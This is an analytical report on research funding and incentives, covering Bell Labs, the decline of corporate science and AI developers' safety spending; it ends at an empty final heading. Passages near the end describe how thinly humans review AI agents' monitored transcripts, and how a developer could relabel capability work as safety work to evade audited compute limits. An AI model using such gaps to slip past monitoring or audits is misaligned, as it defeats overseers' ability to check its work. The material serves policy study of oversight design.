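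Babina and colleagues followed about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. Federal funding for a narrow field, such as research on heart disease, sometimes fell temporarily by 40% or more. They compared researchers in those fields with researchers whose fields had no such cut. The two groups had been on similar paths before the cuts, which seem unrelated to how promising the field was.

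- Researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and the missing ones tended to be more basic and more cited.
- Their chance of founding a high-tech start-up fell by about 80% of the average rate.
- Their chance of being an inventor on a patent roughly doubled, but the extra patents tended to be of lower quality.

All these effects came from researchers who had no recent grant to live on when the cut arrived.

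Researchers' total funding fell by 14%, but private funding rose by 29% in fields that received any. Because a shortage of money alone wouldn't explain the rise in patenting, Babina and colleagues attribute much of it to the terms attached to private funding. Federal grants generally leave researchers free to publish their results or start a company, while contracts with companies give the sponsor broad rights over what they discover. In more than 40% of cases where a company owned one of these researchers' patents, that company had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected by chance.

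This is probably the best evidence that funding sources change research, because the researchers didn't choose the cuts. It also bears on whether others can use the results, which matters for AI safety because a technique that one developer keeps to itself protects only that developer's users. However, the study counts papers in a mainly medical database, and it compares public money with company contracts rather than with shareholder investment. A company that sponsors a professor wants something it can own, whereas a shareholder in an AI developer may not mind if the developer publishes a safety technique that costs it nothing to share.

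Public money carries its own risk, because politicians can withdraw it. By the mid-1970s, political pressure had cut American military funding for university research by nearly two-thirds, and the funding never fully recovered. *Retreating from Science* (Gross, 2026) finds that universities then had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Young scientists who had relied on military money were more likely than their peers to leave universities, often for industry. Some became more likely to patent, as also happened after the later cuts, but science-based innovation in the affected technologies seems to have declined overall.

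### Short grants and long grants

Funders that don't seek a profit can still want results quickly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, reviews its grants after short periods, expects scientists to deliver results they specified in advance, and is unforgiving of failure when it decides on renewals. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large charity, gives biologists more time and freedom to change course.

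*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; journal version 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with scientists funded by the NIH. HHMI picks outstanding scientists, so a simple comparison would mostly reflect that selection. The study therefore gave the most weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the HHMI scientists, and compared how each group's work changed. The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. They also changed topics in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

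The charity may have spotted promise in researchers that their records didn't show, and weighting can't correct for that. Still, Azoulay plausibly argues in MIT News that researchers will try new directions only if they believe that "short-term failure will not be punished."

Neither funder wanted a profit, so the profit motive cannot explain the difference. Some of what people blame on investors may therefore be due to short deadlines, which any funder can impose or remove.

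### Why early research might belong in universities

*Academic Freedom, Private-Sector Focus, and the Process of Innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) bases its argument for public research on who decides what a scientist works on, rather than on the usual claim that companies can't capture enough of the research's value. A university lets scientists choose their own projects, and they will work for less in return, but they may choose useless ones. A company can tell scientists what to work on, but has to pay them more to accept it.

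Suppose a product worth 100 needs three successive stages of research, and each has a 50% chance of success if the scientist works on it. A stage costs 10 in a company. It costs only 4 in a university, but there is a one in five chance that the scientist there works on something else, which ends the project. The table starts with the last stage because success in an earlier stage is worth only what the rest of the project is expected to earn.

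| Stage | Value of success | Expected gain in a company | Expected gain in a university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 100 | 40 | 36 |
| Second | 40 | 10 | 12 |
| First | 12 | −4 | 0.8 |

The company does better in the last stage, where success is worth so much that it is expensive to let a scientist pursue something else. The university does better in the first two stages, where success is still worth little and lower wages matter more. If companies had to do all three stages, the first would lose 5 on average and nobody would start. So early research can need universities even when a company could capture all of the final value.

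By this reasoning, much exploratory AI safety research belongs in universities, because nobody knows yet which ideas will work. Testing a finished model before release is late-stage work, so it suits a company, if the company wants it done. But this reasoning leaves out harm to outsiders. A company's power to direct its scientists benefits society only if the company directs them to the right work, and scientists with complete freedom may choose to make AI more capable because they find that more interesting.

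### AI research itself

Early-stage research is less cheap in AI than Aghion and colleagues have in mind, because even an exploratory experiment may need a lot of computing power. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) described how companies had come to dominate a field that universities used to lead. Thompson told MIT Sloan that academics were getting "priced out". According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Google at one time spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the American government allocated to all non-defence academic AI research. By 2024, 90% of notable AI models came from industry.

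An earlier study, *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger and colleagues, 2020), measured how widely AI papers posted online were spread across topics. The range of topics grew when deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, first became popular, but then stopped growing and may have begun to shrink. Companies worked on a narrower range than universities and public bodies did, with more on language, images and searching for information, which are useful to internet businesses. Elite American universities that often worked with companies also had narrow ranges, while smaller institutions seemed to cover a wider variety of topics.

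These results describe AI research before ChatGPT, and they don't show that company money caused the narrowing. Deep learning worked, so researchers anywhere had good reason to drop the alternatives. Elite universities may also have worked with companies because the two already had similar research interests. But the topics companies choose probably spread, because other researchers build on their work. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites later work by Klinger and colleagues, in which papers involving companies received about twice as many citations as other papers.

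*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compares papers funded by the largest technology companies with publicly funded papers and unfunded ones. The papers funded by Big Tech are more influential, but they also cite one another more and favour recent work. Researchers who overlook older work could miss ideas that would make AI safer. But these citation patterns may also arise because Big Tech chooses to fund people who already work in fast-moving areas, where most of the relevant papers are recent and come from a few laboratories.

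A narrow range of topics isn't necessarily bad for safety. If nearly everyone builds the same kind of model, safety researchers can concentrate on that kind, and one good technique will help everywhere. Narrowing does the most damage if it draws funding and researchers away from a rival approach that would have been easier to inspect. The theory of clean and dirty technology describes a similar danger when one technology gains an early lead. We can't tell from topic counts whether such a rival approach exists.

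In the evidence most directly about safety, *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that corporate researchers concentrate on work done before a model's release, such as alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and testing. They pay less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Profit doesn't fully explain this pattern, because alignment and testing can protect people who aren't customers, and companies can't capture all of that benefit. But although a developer can release a biased model, it needs one that follows instructions before it has anything to sell.

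## What happened in corporate research laboratories

Companies with shareholders have sometimes paid for slow, exploratory research. Bell Labs, the laboratory of the American telephone company AT&T, produced the transistor, the laser and the mathematical theory of information. AT&T had shareholders, but until 1984 it also had a monopoly. Its history therefore offers some evidence on whether companies favor shorter research projects because of shareholders or because of competition and unsteady revenue.

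### How telephone bills paid for Bell Labs

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T owned most of the American telephone system. Its group of companies, the Bell System, included local telephone companies, a long-distance network and Western Electric, which made the equipment. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) puts the Bell System's share of local telephone service in the 1970s at more than 85% and its share of telephone equipment at 82%. AT&T and Western Electric jointly owned Bell Labs.

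Western Electric paid Bell Labs to design particular products, while the money for research and early development came from telephone bills. Under "licence contracts", each local telephone company paid AT&T 1% of its revenue for research and other central services. From October 1974, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision No. 90362* (1979), each company instead paid a share of AT&T's actual costs. State regulators let the companies pass these payments on to customers, so the arrangement worked like a small tax on telephone service. The National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) credits this arrangement with almost six decades of stable funding.

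Noll, an engineer who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s, estimates in his history *Memories* (2015) that the Bell System spent 2.8% of its revenue on research and development in the middle of that decade, including only 0.3% on research. William Baker, who ran the research department from 1955 to 1973, told Noll that managers chose the areas of research but did so in a way that left researchers feeling free.

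Customers had no say in this. In the year to April 1976, the licence contracts paid for $218 million of research and early development at Bell Labs. The staff of the California Public Utilities Commission argued that $154 million of it was the first stage of developing Western Electric's products, so Western Electric should pay. Rival suppliers pointed to an office telephone exchange on which Bell Labs had spent about $7 million of telephone customers' money in two years. The commission agreed that customers shouldn't fund products meant to compete with other companies', but it couldn't order the local company to stop paying AT&T. It could only exclude such payments from the costs it considered when setting telephone prices.

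### Why reliability paid

Until about 1968, telephone companies provided almost all the telephones in American homes and offices. They also kept ownership of the telephones, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* against AT&T noted in 1974. When a telephone broke, the company had to send someone to repair it.

Suppose a sturdier telephone costs $40 more to make and saves $6 a year in repairs for 20 years. Those savings are worth $75 today to an owner who requires a 5% return, which justifies the extra $40, but only $24 to an owner who requires 25%. A manufacturer that sells telephones and leaves repairs to the buyer gains only if buyers will pay extra for a telephone that lasts. AT&T owned the telephones it made, and its investors accepted low returns over long periods, so it had good reason to make its telephones last.

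Equipment in telephone exchanges had to last even longer. Engineers writing in the *Bell System Technical Journal* (1969) thought the electronic switches of the day might still be in use 20 to 40 years later.

Some of Bell's most influential reliability work began with factory inspections. In May 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer who soon joined the new Bell Labs, wrote a memo with a sketch of the first control chart. In the memo, reprinted in Hunter's *The First Control Chart*, he proposed a report that would show whether changes in the percentage of defective equipment were significant. Suppose a factory makes telephones in batches of 400, and 2% are usually faulty. An average batch has 8 faulty telephones, but chance alone will often produce 5 or 12. With the usual limits, set three standard deviations from the average, an inspector looks for a cause only if a batch has more than 16. Adjusting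 the machines after every slightly bad batch would make the output less consistent. Two other Bell Labs statisticians, Dodge and Romig, worked out how to judge a whole batch from a sample, and NIST, the American standards agency, traces much of modern statistical quality control to the three of them.

The first transatlantic telephone cable, which opened in 1956, needed far more reliable parts. Bell Labs designed the deep-sea section, which had a repeater (an amplifier with three vacuum tubes) every 69 km. According to *Electron Tubes for the Transatlantic Cable System* (1957), a tube in a home radio or television typically lasted a few thousand hours, but replacing one on the seabed could cost several hundred thousand dollars. The engineers therefore wanted the cable to run for perhaps twenty years without a tube failure. If tubes fail at random and at a steady rate, 100 tubes need an average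 life of about 19,000 years to have a 90% chance of meeting that target. Nobody could test for that directly, so the engineers ran the tubes for long periods before use, tested them in detail and selected them one by one.

They also chose vacuum tubes over Bell Labs' own invention, the transistor, because the transistor was still unproven. Engineers acknowledged in *The Bell System Technical Journal* (1957) that transistors need less power, so a cable using them could have more repeaters and carry a wider range of frequencies. But Hackaday's *What Lies Beneath the First Transatlantic Communications Cables* (2016) reports that not one tube failed in 22 years. RF Cafe mentions only one interruption, which happened when a trawler snagged the cable.

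For electronic switches, the computers that connect calls, the target was no more than a few minutes out of service a year. Toy (1978), in *Fault-Tolerant Design of Local ESS Processors*, adds that they were allowed to mishandle at most 0.01% of calls. Bell Labs met such targets mainly by giving each switch two processors, so that one could take over when the other failed. The switch then stops only if the second processor fails while engineers are repairing the first. On average, the time until that happens is

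μ/(2λ²)

where λ is the failure rate of one processor and μ is the repair rate. Suppose a processor fails once every 1,000 hours and takes 4 hours to repair. A switch with one processor would be out of service for about 35 hours a year, while a switch with two would stop about once in 14 years. Halving the repair time would double that to 28 years.

The formula assumes that the second processor always takes over correctly, but Toy attributes 35% of processor downtime to failures of the recovery process, about 30% to mistakes by staff, 20% to hardware and 15% to software. Bell Labs prepared for faults by deliberately causing them and recording what happened, including more than 50,000 in an early trial system. In the large city switches, performance and reliability took priority over cost.

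AT&T's work on cables and switches was reliability work rather than safety work, because a failure cost the company money and inconvenienced its customers but harmed hardly anyone else. The same incentives would not have led AT&T to protect people who weren't its customers. Polluting was still profitable for DuPont, which also had a famous laboratory.

### After the monopoly ended

The government sued AT&T in 1974 for shutting out competitors. AT&T settled in 1982, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. AT&T kept Western Electric, the long-distance network and most of Bell Labs, but the local companies stopped paying it licence fees.

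Noll studied the breakup's effects on research for the National Science Foundation a few years later and found that funding and staff had held up well. According to figures in the National Research Council's report, the number of researchers at Bell's successor companies rose from about 1,200 in 1981 to 1,920 in 1997, then fell to 1,570 in 2001. Their spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001. If those figures aren't adjusted for inflation, real spending hardly changed, because American consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period.

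The kind of research changed more than the amount. People inside and outside the laboratories told the National Research Council that by the mid-2000s, 80 to 90% of the work was short-term. That figure rests on their accounts, since companies don't publish such records. But company researchers' share of papers in a leading communications journal fell from about 70% in 1970 to 7% in 2003, partly because universities published more.

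AT&T made its deepest research cuts long after the break-up. Its research spending fell from almost $140 million in 2001 to less than $60 million in 2004, as its income from traditional telephone service shrank. Shareholders had also owned AT&T in its best years, so the loss of secure revenue explains the timing of the cuts better than shareholder ownership does.

The break-up also made research harder to profit from. Suppose an invention would save the whole telephone industry $100 million and cost $50 million to develop. A company with 85% of the industry would save $85 million, so it would pay for the research. If seven equal companies shared that 85%, each would save about $12 million, and none would pay for the research alone. The seven regional companies did set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, but they committed to it for only about five to seven years and later sold it. Its research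 then changed radically as it looked for other customers.

In the National Research Council's view, venture capital didn't fill the gap because it pays for developing products that will soon sell, not for the research behind them. It was also unsteady, with venture investment in telecommunications falling from nearly $5 billion in the second quarter of 2000 to about $560 million a quarter two years later.

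But invention increased in the wider industry. Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it hadn't. After the break-up, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the comparison, and the patents covered a wider variety of technical approaches. Research and development spending across the industry also jumped, so companies weren't just patenting more of what they already invented. Bell's own patents fell by about 24%, but the number of its most important ones didn't fall.

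These figures show that a great laboratory can decline without research declining overall, since other companies may be doing more. They don't measure changes in the reliability of telephone service.

### Xerox PARC and IBM

Secure funding doesn't ensure that a company uses what its laboratory discovers. PARC, the laboratory of Xerox, which made its money from photocopiers, invented the graphical user interface, which lets people operate a computer through pictures on a screen. But Apple and Microsoft made most of the money from it, as Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi point out in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*.

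One reason may be that a company can most easily use discoveries close to its existing business. AT&T could use a better amplifier, switch or plastic somewhere in its network, while Xerox would have had to succeed in an unfamiliar industry. Google DeepMind, which is also funded by its parent company, is closer to Bell Labs because Google can use better AI in much of what it sells. A safety team could be in PARC's position even within a rich company. It might have all the money it needs and find a safer way to build a model, but the product teams might not want to adopt it, and measures of safety spending would not show this.

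IBM kept its laboratory open but told research units to become more commercial. In 1989 it also changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn between a quarter and a half of their points through patents. Arora and colleagues found that IBM's scientific publications rose from 594 in 1981 to 1,212 in 1992, then fell to 602 in 2006, while its patents rose from 384 in 1980 to 3,626 in 2006. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of unmeasured work would predict a similar shift, because scientists had less time for work that earned no points. But publications kept rising for three years after the change, so the new points system probably doesn't fully explain the decline. IBM's shareholders may have wanted a more commercial laboratory, though they also owned the company while its publications were doubling.

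### The decline of science in large companies

The same shift happened across much of American industry. Arora and colleagues studied more than 4,000 listed companies from 1980 to 2006. Employees of these companies wrote or co-wrote about 452,000 scientific articles. The number of articles a typical publishing company produced each year fell by about 20% per decade, and by 25% at companies that had already been publishing in the early 1980s. The number fell mostly in influential journals and hardly changed in the least influential ones. Meanwhile, the average number of patents per company roughly doubled.

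The three simple explanations are that research became less useful to the companies, that it became more expensive, or that they began to keep their results secret. Arora and colleagues use share prices to compare the first two. They find that the scientific expertise a company already had became less valuable. At a company with an established research programme, each publication was associated with about $900,000 of stock-market value in the first decade and $295,000 in the second. If research had become more expensive, existing expertise should have become more valuable, just as existing houses do when building costs rise.

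Secrecy doesn't explain this well either. A company that plans to publish nothing should still pay for scientific expertise when it buys another company. But across nearly 27,000 acquisitions, the link between the target's publications and its price almost disappeared in later years, while patents kept their value.

Companies did less scientific research themselves but continued to use science. Their patents cited scientific articles more often over time, and those articles were no older than before, averaging about ten years. Economists disagree about why companies did less research.

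Outside research became cheaper as universities began to license their discoveries actively, after a change in the law in 1980, and as more start-ups could raise venture capital. In a survey of American firms that had innovated between 2007 and 2009, 49% said that their most important new product had come from outside. A company that can buy an idea after someone else has shown that it works has less reason to run its own laboratory. In later work, however, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi argue that small firms and university licensing offices can't fully replace large laboratories, which brought many disciplines together to solve big technical problems.

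**Competition** can discourage corporate research because it leaves companies with less profit to fund it and because rivals may use their discoveries. It can also encourage research by giving companies a reason to get ahead of their rivals. An earlier version of the study by Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi links the decline in corporate research to globalisation and to companies concentrating on fewer lines of business. Studies of competition from Chinese imports found opposite effects on patenting, which rose at affected European firms and fell at affected American ones.

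Early in the twentieth century, companies such as DuPont built laboratories partly because they feared antitrust action. A company that can't buy its rivals can grow by inventing something instead, so weaker enforcement would make laboratories less necessary. Antitrust enforcement had the opposite effect at AT&T, where the government's lawsuit ended the monopoly that had paid for the research.

**Shareholder pressure.** In 1960, 12% of the shares on the New York Stock Exchange changed hands in a year. By 2010, annual turnover on American exchanges was about 300%, so investors held a share for four months on average. *Killing the Golden Goose*, a post on the blog The Past Speaks, calls the growing emphasis on shareholder value since 1976 the most obvious explanation for the decline. Arora and colleagues list short-termism as a possible cause but call the evidence "hardly conclusive".

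The share-price results from Arora and colleagues can't show whether research became less valuable to companies. If investors became too impatient to value long-term research, its market value would fall even if its real value to the company hadn't changed. Arora and colleagues describe the managers who cut research as following market signals, but those signals could have been wrong.

Their European data for 1997 to 2007 provide a better test because they include companies with no stock-market listing. Scientific publications fell at about the same rate in listed and unlisted companies. If pressure from the stock market were the main cause, listed companies should have cut back faster. This counts against Stein's share-price theory as the main explanation, but not against the profit motive, because most unlisted companies also have owners who want a return. Cheaper outside research fits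 this result better, since it would affect both kinds of company.

It also fits AI safety poorly. A drug company can buy a start-up's molecule, but an AI developer can't easily outsource tests of an unreleased model to people without access to it.

### Secure revenue and its price

Bell Labs shows that a company with shareholders can support long-term research. But AT&T's shares were unusual, because regulation limited the company's earnings from a success and let it recover reasonable costs. Its shareholders were therefore somewhat like the bank in the invented start-up, which gains nothing when a gamble succeeds. Shareholders in the largest AI developers are counting on enormous growth, so they may be less patient.

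A monopoly isn't enough to produce a laboratory like Bell Labs. Plenty of water and gas companies have had local monopolies without inventing anything like the transistor. AT&T also had managers who valued research, a telephone network that could benefit from many kinds of discoveries, and equipment that it expected to own for decades. People remember Bell Labs because it succeeded, and we can't tell from one exceptional laboratory how much each of these conditions mattered.

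The monopoly did serious harm. For years AT&T stopped customers from attaching other companies' equipment, and it adopted some of Bell Labs' own inventions slowly or not at all. According to Noll, AT&T spent more than $500 million on the Picturephone, a video telephone that it introduced in Chicago in 1971, after almost no research into demand. Western Electric became inefficient because the local companies had to buy from it. Once they were free to choose, its share of the successor companies' equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, as Watzinger and Schnitzer note.

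AT&T could also restrict who used its inventions. A 1956 settlement with the government made it license 7,820 existing patents without charge, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, and barred it from entering other industries. The National Research Council credits the compulsory licensing of the transistor patent with creating the semiconductor industry. An AI developer with a monopoly might have plenty of money for safety research and no competitors pressing it to move quickly. But any developers in countries where the monopoly didn't apply would benefit from this research only if the monopolist shared what it learned.

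Like AT&T, most AI developers operate what they build and charge for access to it, so an outage immediately loses them money. They lose less from other failures, which mostly harm customers and third parties. Developers also replace their models every year or two, so they have little reason to build one that will last twenty years. A secure income would give a developer more time for safety research, but it wouldn't by itself make the developer bear the losses its failures cause others.

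## How much AI developers spend on safety

Most of the available figures on what AI developers spend on safety come from the developers themselves or from people who worked for them. We know how much telephone customers paid for research at Bell Labs in a particular year because AT&T's regulators examined its costs. No regulator sets the prices of AI models, so none has had the same reason to examine developers' safety spending.

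### One week at Anthropic

The clearest figure comes from Anthropic and covers one week. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company published on 17 September 2026, estimates that safety research took about 6% of its R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. R&D compute is the computing power Anthropic uses for research and training rather than for serving customers.

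Anthropic calls this 6% estimate conservative, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The estimate excludes work that makes models both safer and more capable, which would presumably include human-feedback training of the kind used for ChatGPT. It also excludes the computing power used to run Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to detect misuse.

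The safety share was higher, at about 12%, within the research that AI systems carried out. If that research used a quarter of all R&D compute, for example, the safety share of the rest would be only 4%. One possible reason for the difference is that large training runs use a lot of compute and are almost entirely capability work.

The timing of training runs also makes figures from a single week unreliable. Suppose safety researchers use 6 units of computing power every week, while everyone else uses 94 units in a week with a large training run and 54 in a week without one. The safety share rises from 6% to 10% when the run ends, even though the safety researchers' use hasn't changed.

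Anthropic chose to measure computing power partly because outsiders can check it, though that doesn't make it a good measure of effort. The company calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

### People, computing power and money

Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as Anthropic pointed out when it published the 6% figure. For example, a developer might have 20 safety researchers who use 1 unit of computing power each and 80 capability researchers who use 4 units each. Safety would then have 20% of the researchers but only 6% of the computing power. If the developer paid $8 billion for computing power and $2 billion for researchers, safety would get about 9% of the money. But safety would also have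 6% of the computing power at a developer where only six out of 100 researchers worked on safety and every researcher used the same amount.

Some useful safety work takes almost no computing power. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Anthropic's model Claude checks each conversation for misuse right after replying. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only a short instruction and a few words of output. On one recent model, it caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger filter flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. The method has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. A developer that replaced an expensive filter with this method might be just as safe while appearing to spend less on safety.

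Counting staff avoids this problem but is becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Two safety teams of ten people could therefore do very different amounts of research, depending on how many agents each can run. Staff numbers are still a partial measure of human attention, which Wilmers and colleagues identify as the new bottleneck. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents uses very little human attention. According to IT之家, the monitors that review agents' finished work flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them.

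### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, the team had never received anything close to that amount.

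One of them told Kahn that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. The promise was also for 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had already secured, so the team's share would shrink as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, then used 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth. The table gives the team's share of each year's total if OpenAI kept its promise.

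| What the promise meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units every year | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 units every year | 5% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later put the team's actual share at around 1 to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Under the last interpretation in the table, OpenAI could have given the team that little and still claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team.

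OpenAI's researchers can ask for extra computing power between quarterly budgets, and Kahn's sources said that managers routinely rejected the team's requests. The team's low share of computing power therefore didn't simply reflect research that needs few chips, and the rejections are stronger evidence of neglect than the share itself. The team did publish some work, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said that the shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas.

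The managers' reasons for refusing are less clear. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when the board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team and had voted against Altman, stopped working at the company, and the team lost the one person influential enough to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the problems had existed from the start. OpenAI needed investors' money both before and after November, so internal politics probably explains at least some of the change.

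OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions, and all the sources were anonymous. Some feared losing shares they had already earned, because OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about this term, and that OpenAI had never enforced it and was changing it. Paying staff in shares can evidently affect what the public learns about safety as well as how much safety work gets done.

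About 25 people remained on the team when OpenAI disbanded it and moved them to other jobs. Other teams at the company also employed safety researchers, several of whom left in the same period. Fortune (2024) named eight more people who left that summer. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would now emphasize testing models under development much more than theoretical ways of making future models safe. Such a shift can move safety spending from research with distant benefits to work needed for the next release without changing the total.

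Anthropic has since discussed reserving computing power for safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. OpenAI's experience suggests that any such promise should specify the total from which the share is calculated, the period it covers, and who decides whether the company has kept it.

### What counts as safety spending

The definition of safety can change its share of spending more than most real budget changes would. The table uses an invented developer that spends $1 billion a year. Of that, $720 million pays for 72 units of computing power, and the rest pays for researchers, people who rate the model's answers, and security to stop thieves from copying the model. Each row adds one more activity to the definition of safety.

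| Activity | Computing power (units) | Cost ($ million) | Safety share of computing power so far | Safety share of money so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 4 | 80 | 6% | 8% |
| Misuse filters | 4 | 50 | 11% | 13% |
| Human-feedback training | 10 | 150 | 25% | 28% |
| Security | 0 | 70 | 25% | 35% |
| Everything else | 54 | 650 | | |

The same developer could truthfully report 6% or 35%. If it also included in the total the 28 units it uses to serve customers or leaves idle, the 6% figure would fall to 4%.

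There is a case for including each disputed item. Misuse filters protect people who aren't customers, and so does security, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. But a developer whose owners cared only about profit would still pay for human-feedback training and a good deal of filtering and security, since a stolen model helps its competitors and a scandal drives away business customers. Investor pressure should therefore mainly affect spending in the first row.

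### What company accounts reveal

Companies rarely separate safety research from other research in their accounts. They may also count misuse filters as a cost of serving customers, which would leave the filters out of the research total.

A company about to sell shares has to tell buyers about its business and risks, as Anthropic did in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). After a close reading of the filing, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company is downplaying both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic may intend to spend less on safety, or it may only have wanted to avoid alarming buyers. Mowshowitz also notes that the company had $131 billion on hand, so a lack of cash can't explain a low share of spending on safety, though a shortage of chips or good researchers could.

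Anthropic (2026) also assesses itself against its charter in an annual *Public Benefit Report*, whose first heading is solving the technical problems of AI safety. Progress on these problems matters more than spending, but is much harder for an outsider to judge.

### Proposals for audited disclosure

In November 2026, several researchers proposed requiring AI developers to report how they use their computing power and letting outsiders check the reports. Their main aim is to slow AI development by limiting the computing power used for capability work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI depends on such checks, because a developer could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Auditors would have to confirm that the computing power they can see is used as reported, and that the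 developer isn't using more elsewhere.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work:

1. The developer logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip, for how long, and with what code and data.
2. It converts different chips into a common unit, then uses both AI and people to sort the jobs into capability work and other work. It also estimates how much computing power sat idle.
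3. It publishes the split, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that it classed as non-capability work. It picks these at random, with larger projects more likely to come up.
4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, likewise prefer counting some harmless work as capability work to missing some capability work. They reject counting everything a developer does as capability work, which they consider the simplest and most robust rule, because it would leave no computing power for improving safety or giving the public access to models.

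These definitions suit a limit on capability work better than a measure of safety effort. Work that made models both more honest and more useful would not count as safety effort. Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little computing power as negligible, which is sensible if the aim is to slow AI but ignores much of what safety researchers do. And they would count some narrow product development as non-capability work, so that category includes more than safety work.

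A developer under a limit would be tempted to relabel its work. For example, it could write thousands of difficult programming problems to test whether a model can break into computers, log the project as safety testing, and later use the problems to train a model to program better. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research takes 64% of a developer's computing power and other research takes 4%, so other research makes up 6% of the research total. Moving 6 of the 64 points into the other category would raise that share to 15% without changing what the researchers did. Dean and Larsen warn that developers can misclassify work even without deliberately lying.

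Their random sample of projects would catch some relabelled projects. A sample of 30 would include at least one 96% of the time if relabelled projects made up a tenth of the computing power logged as non-capability work, but only 45% of the time if they made up a fiftieth. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project had been relabelled.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method could withstand determined cheating, but they argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the developer's total computing power, the error is larger than the 4% that goes to safety research in their illustration. An audit that accurate could be used to enforce a limit on capability research, but it might not detect a doubling of safety research.

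The public may also have to trust an auditor's conclusions without seeing the evidence. When the research organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company let it publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it did this to protect information that could help other developers. Any developer with close competitors would have the same reason for secrecy, however it was financed.

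OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based partly on a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how well it predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but noted that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the later stage, in which models learn to solve problems and behave well. Pretraining loss could help show how fast capability is growing, but it can't show how much a developer spends on safety.

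Dean and Larsen want developers to eventually include the split in their financial disclosures, because false statements there carry real penalties. Shareholders would then see the safety share too. In Stein's theory of the share price, managers cut investments that shareholders can't see, so disclosure might protect safety research, but only if shareholders thought the research was worth paying for. Otherwise, they would know what to ask managers to cut.

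### What a fair comparison would need

Even if an audit confirmed the 6% figure, that wouldn't show that investors had lowered the share, because no developer of similar size with different financing reports the same measure for comparison. It also isn't clear that 6% is low, because nobody knows what the right share is.

Comparing Anthropic's own figures over time may be more practical. Anthropic measured the 6% four months before its stock-market listing, and IT之家 reports that the company hopes to keep publishing such data. If the share fell after the listing, the cause could be pressure from shareholders, but it could also be a large training run, or extra money that let capability research grow faster than safety research. For example, if safety research tripled while all other research grew fivefold, the safety share would fall from 6% to less than 4%. A steady share would also be hard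 to interpret, because a company that publishes the figure has a reason to keep it from falling.

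## What safety research AI developers publish

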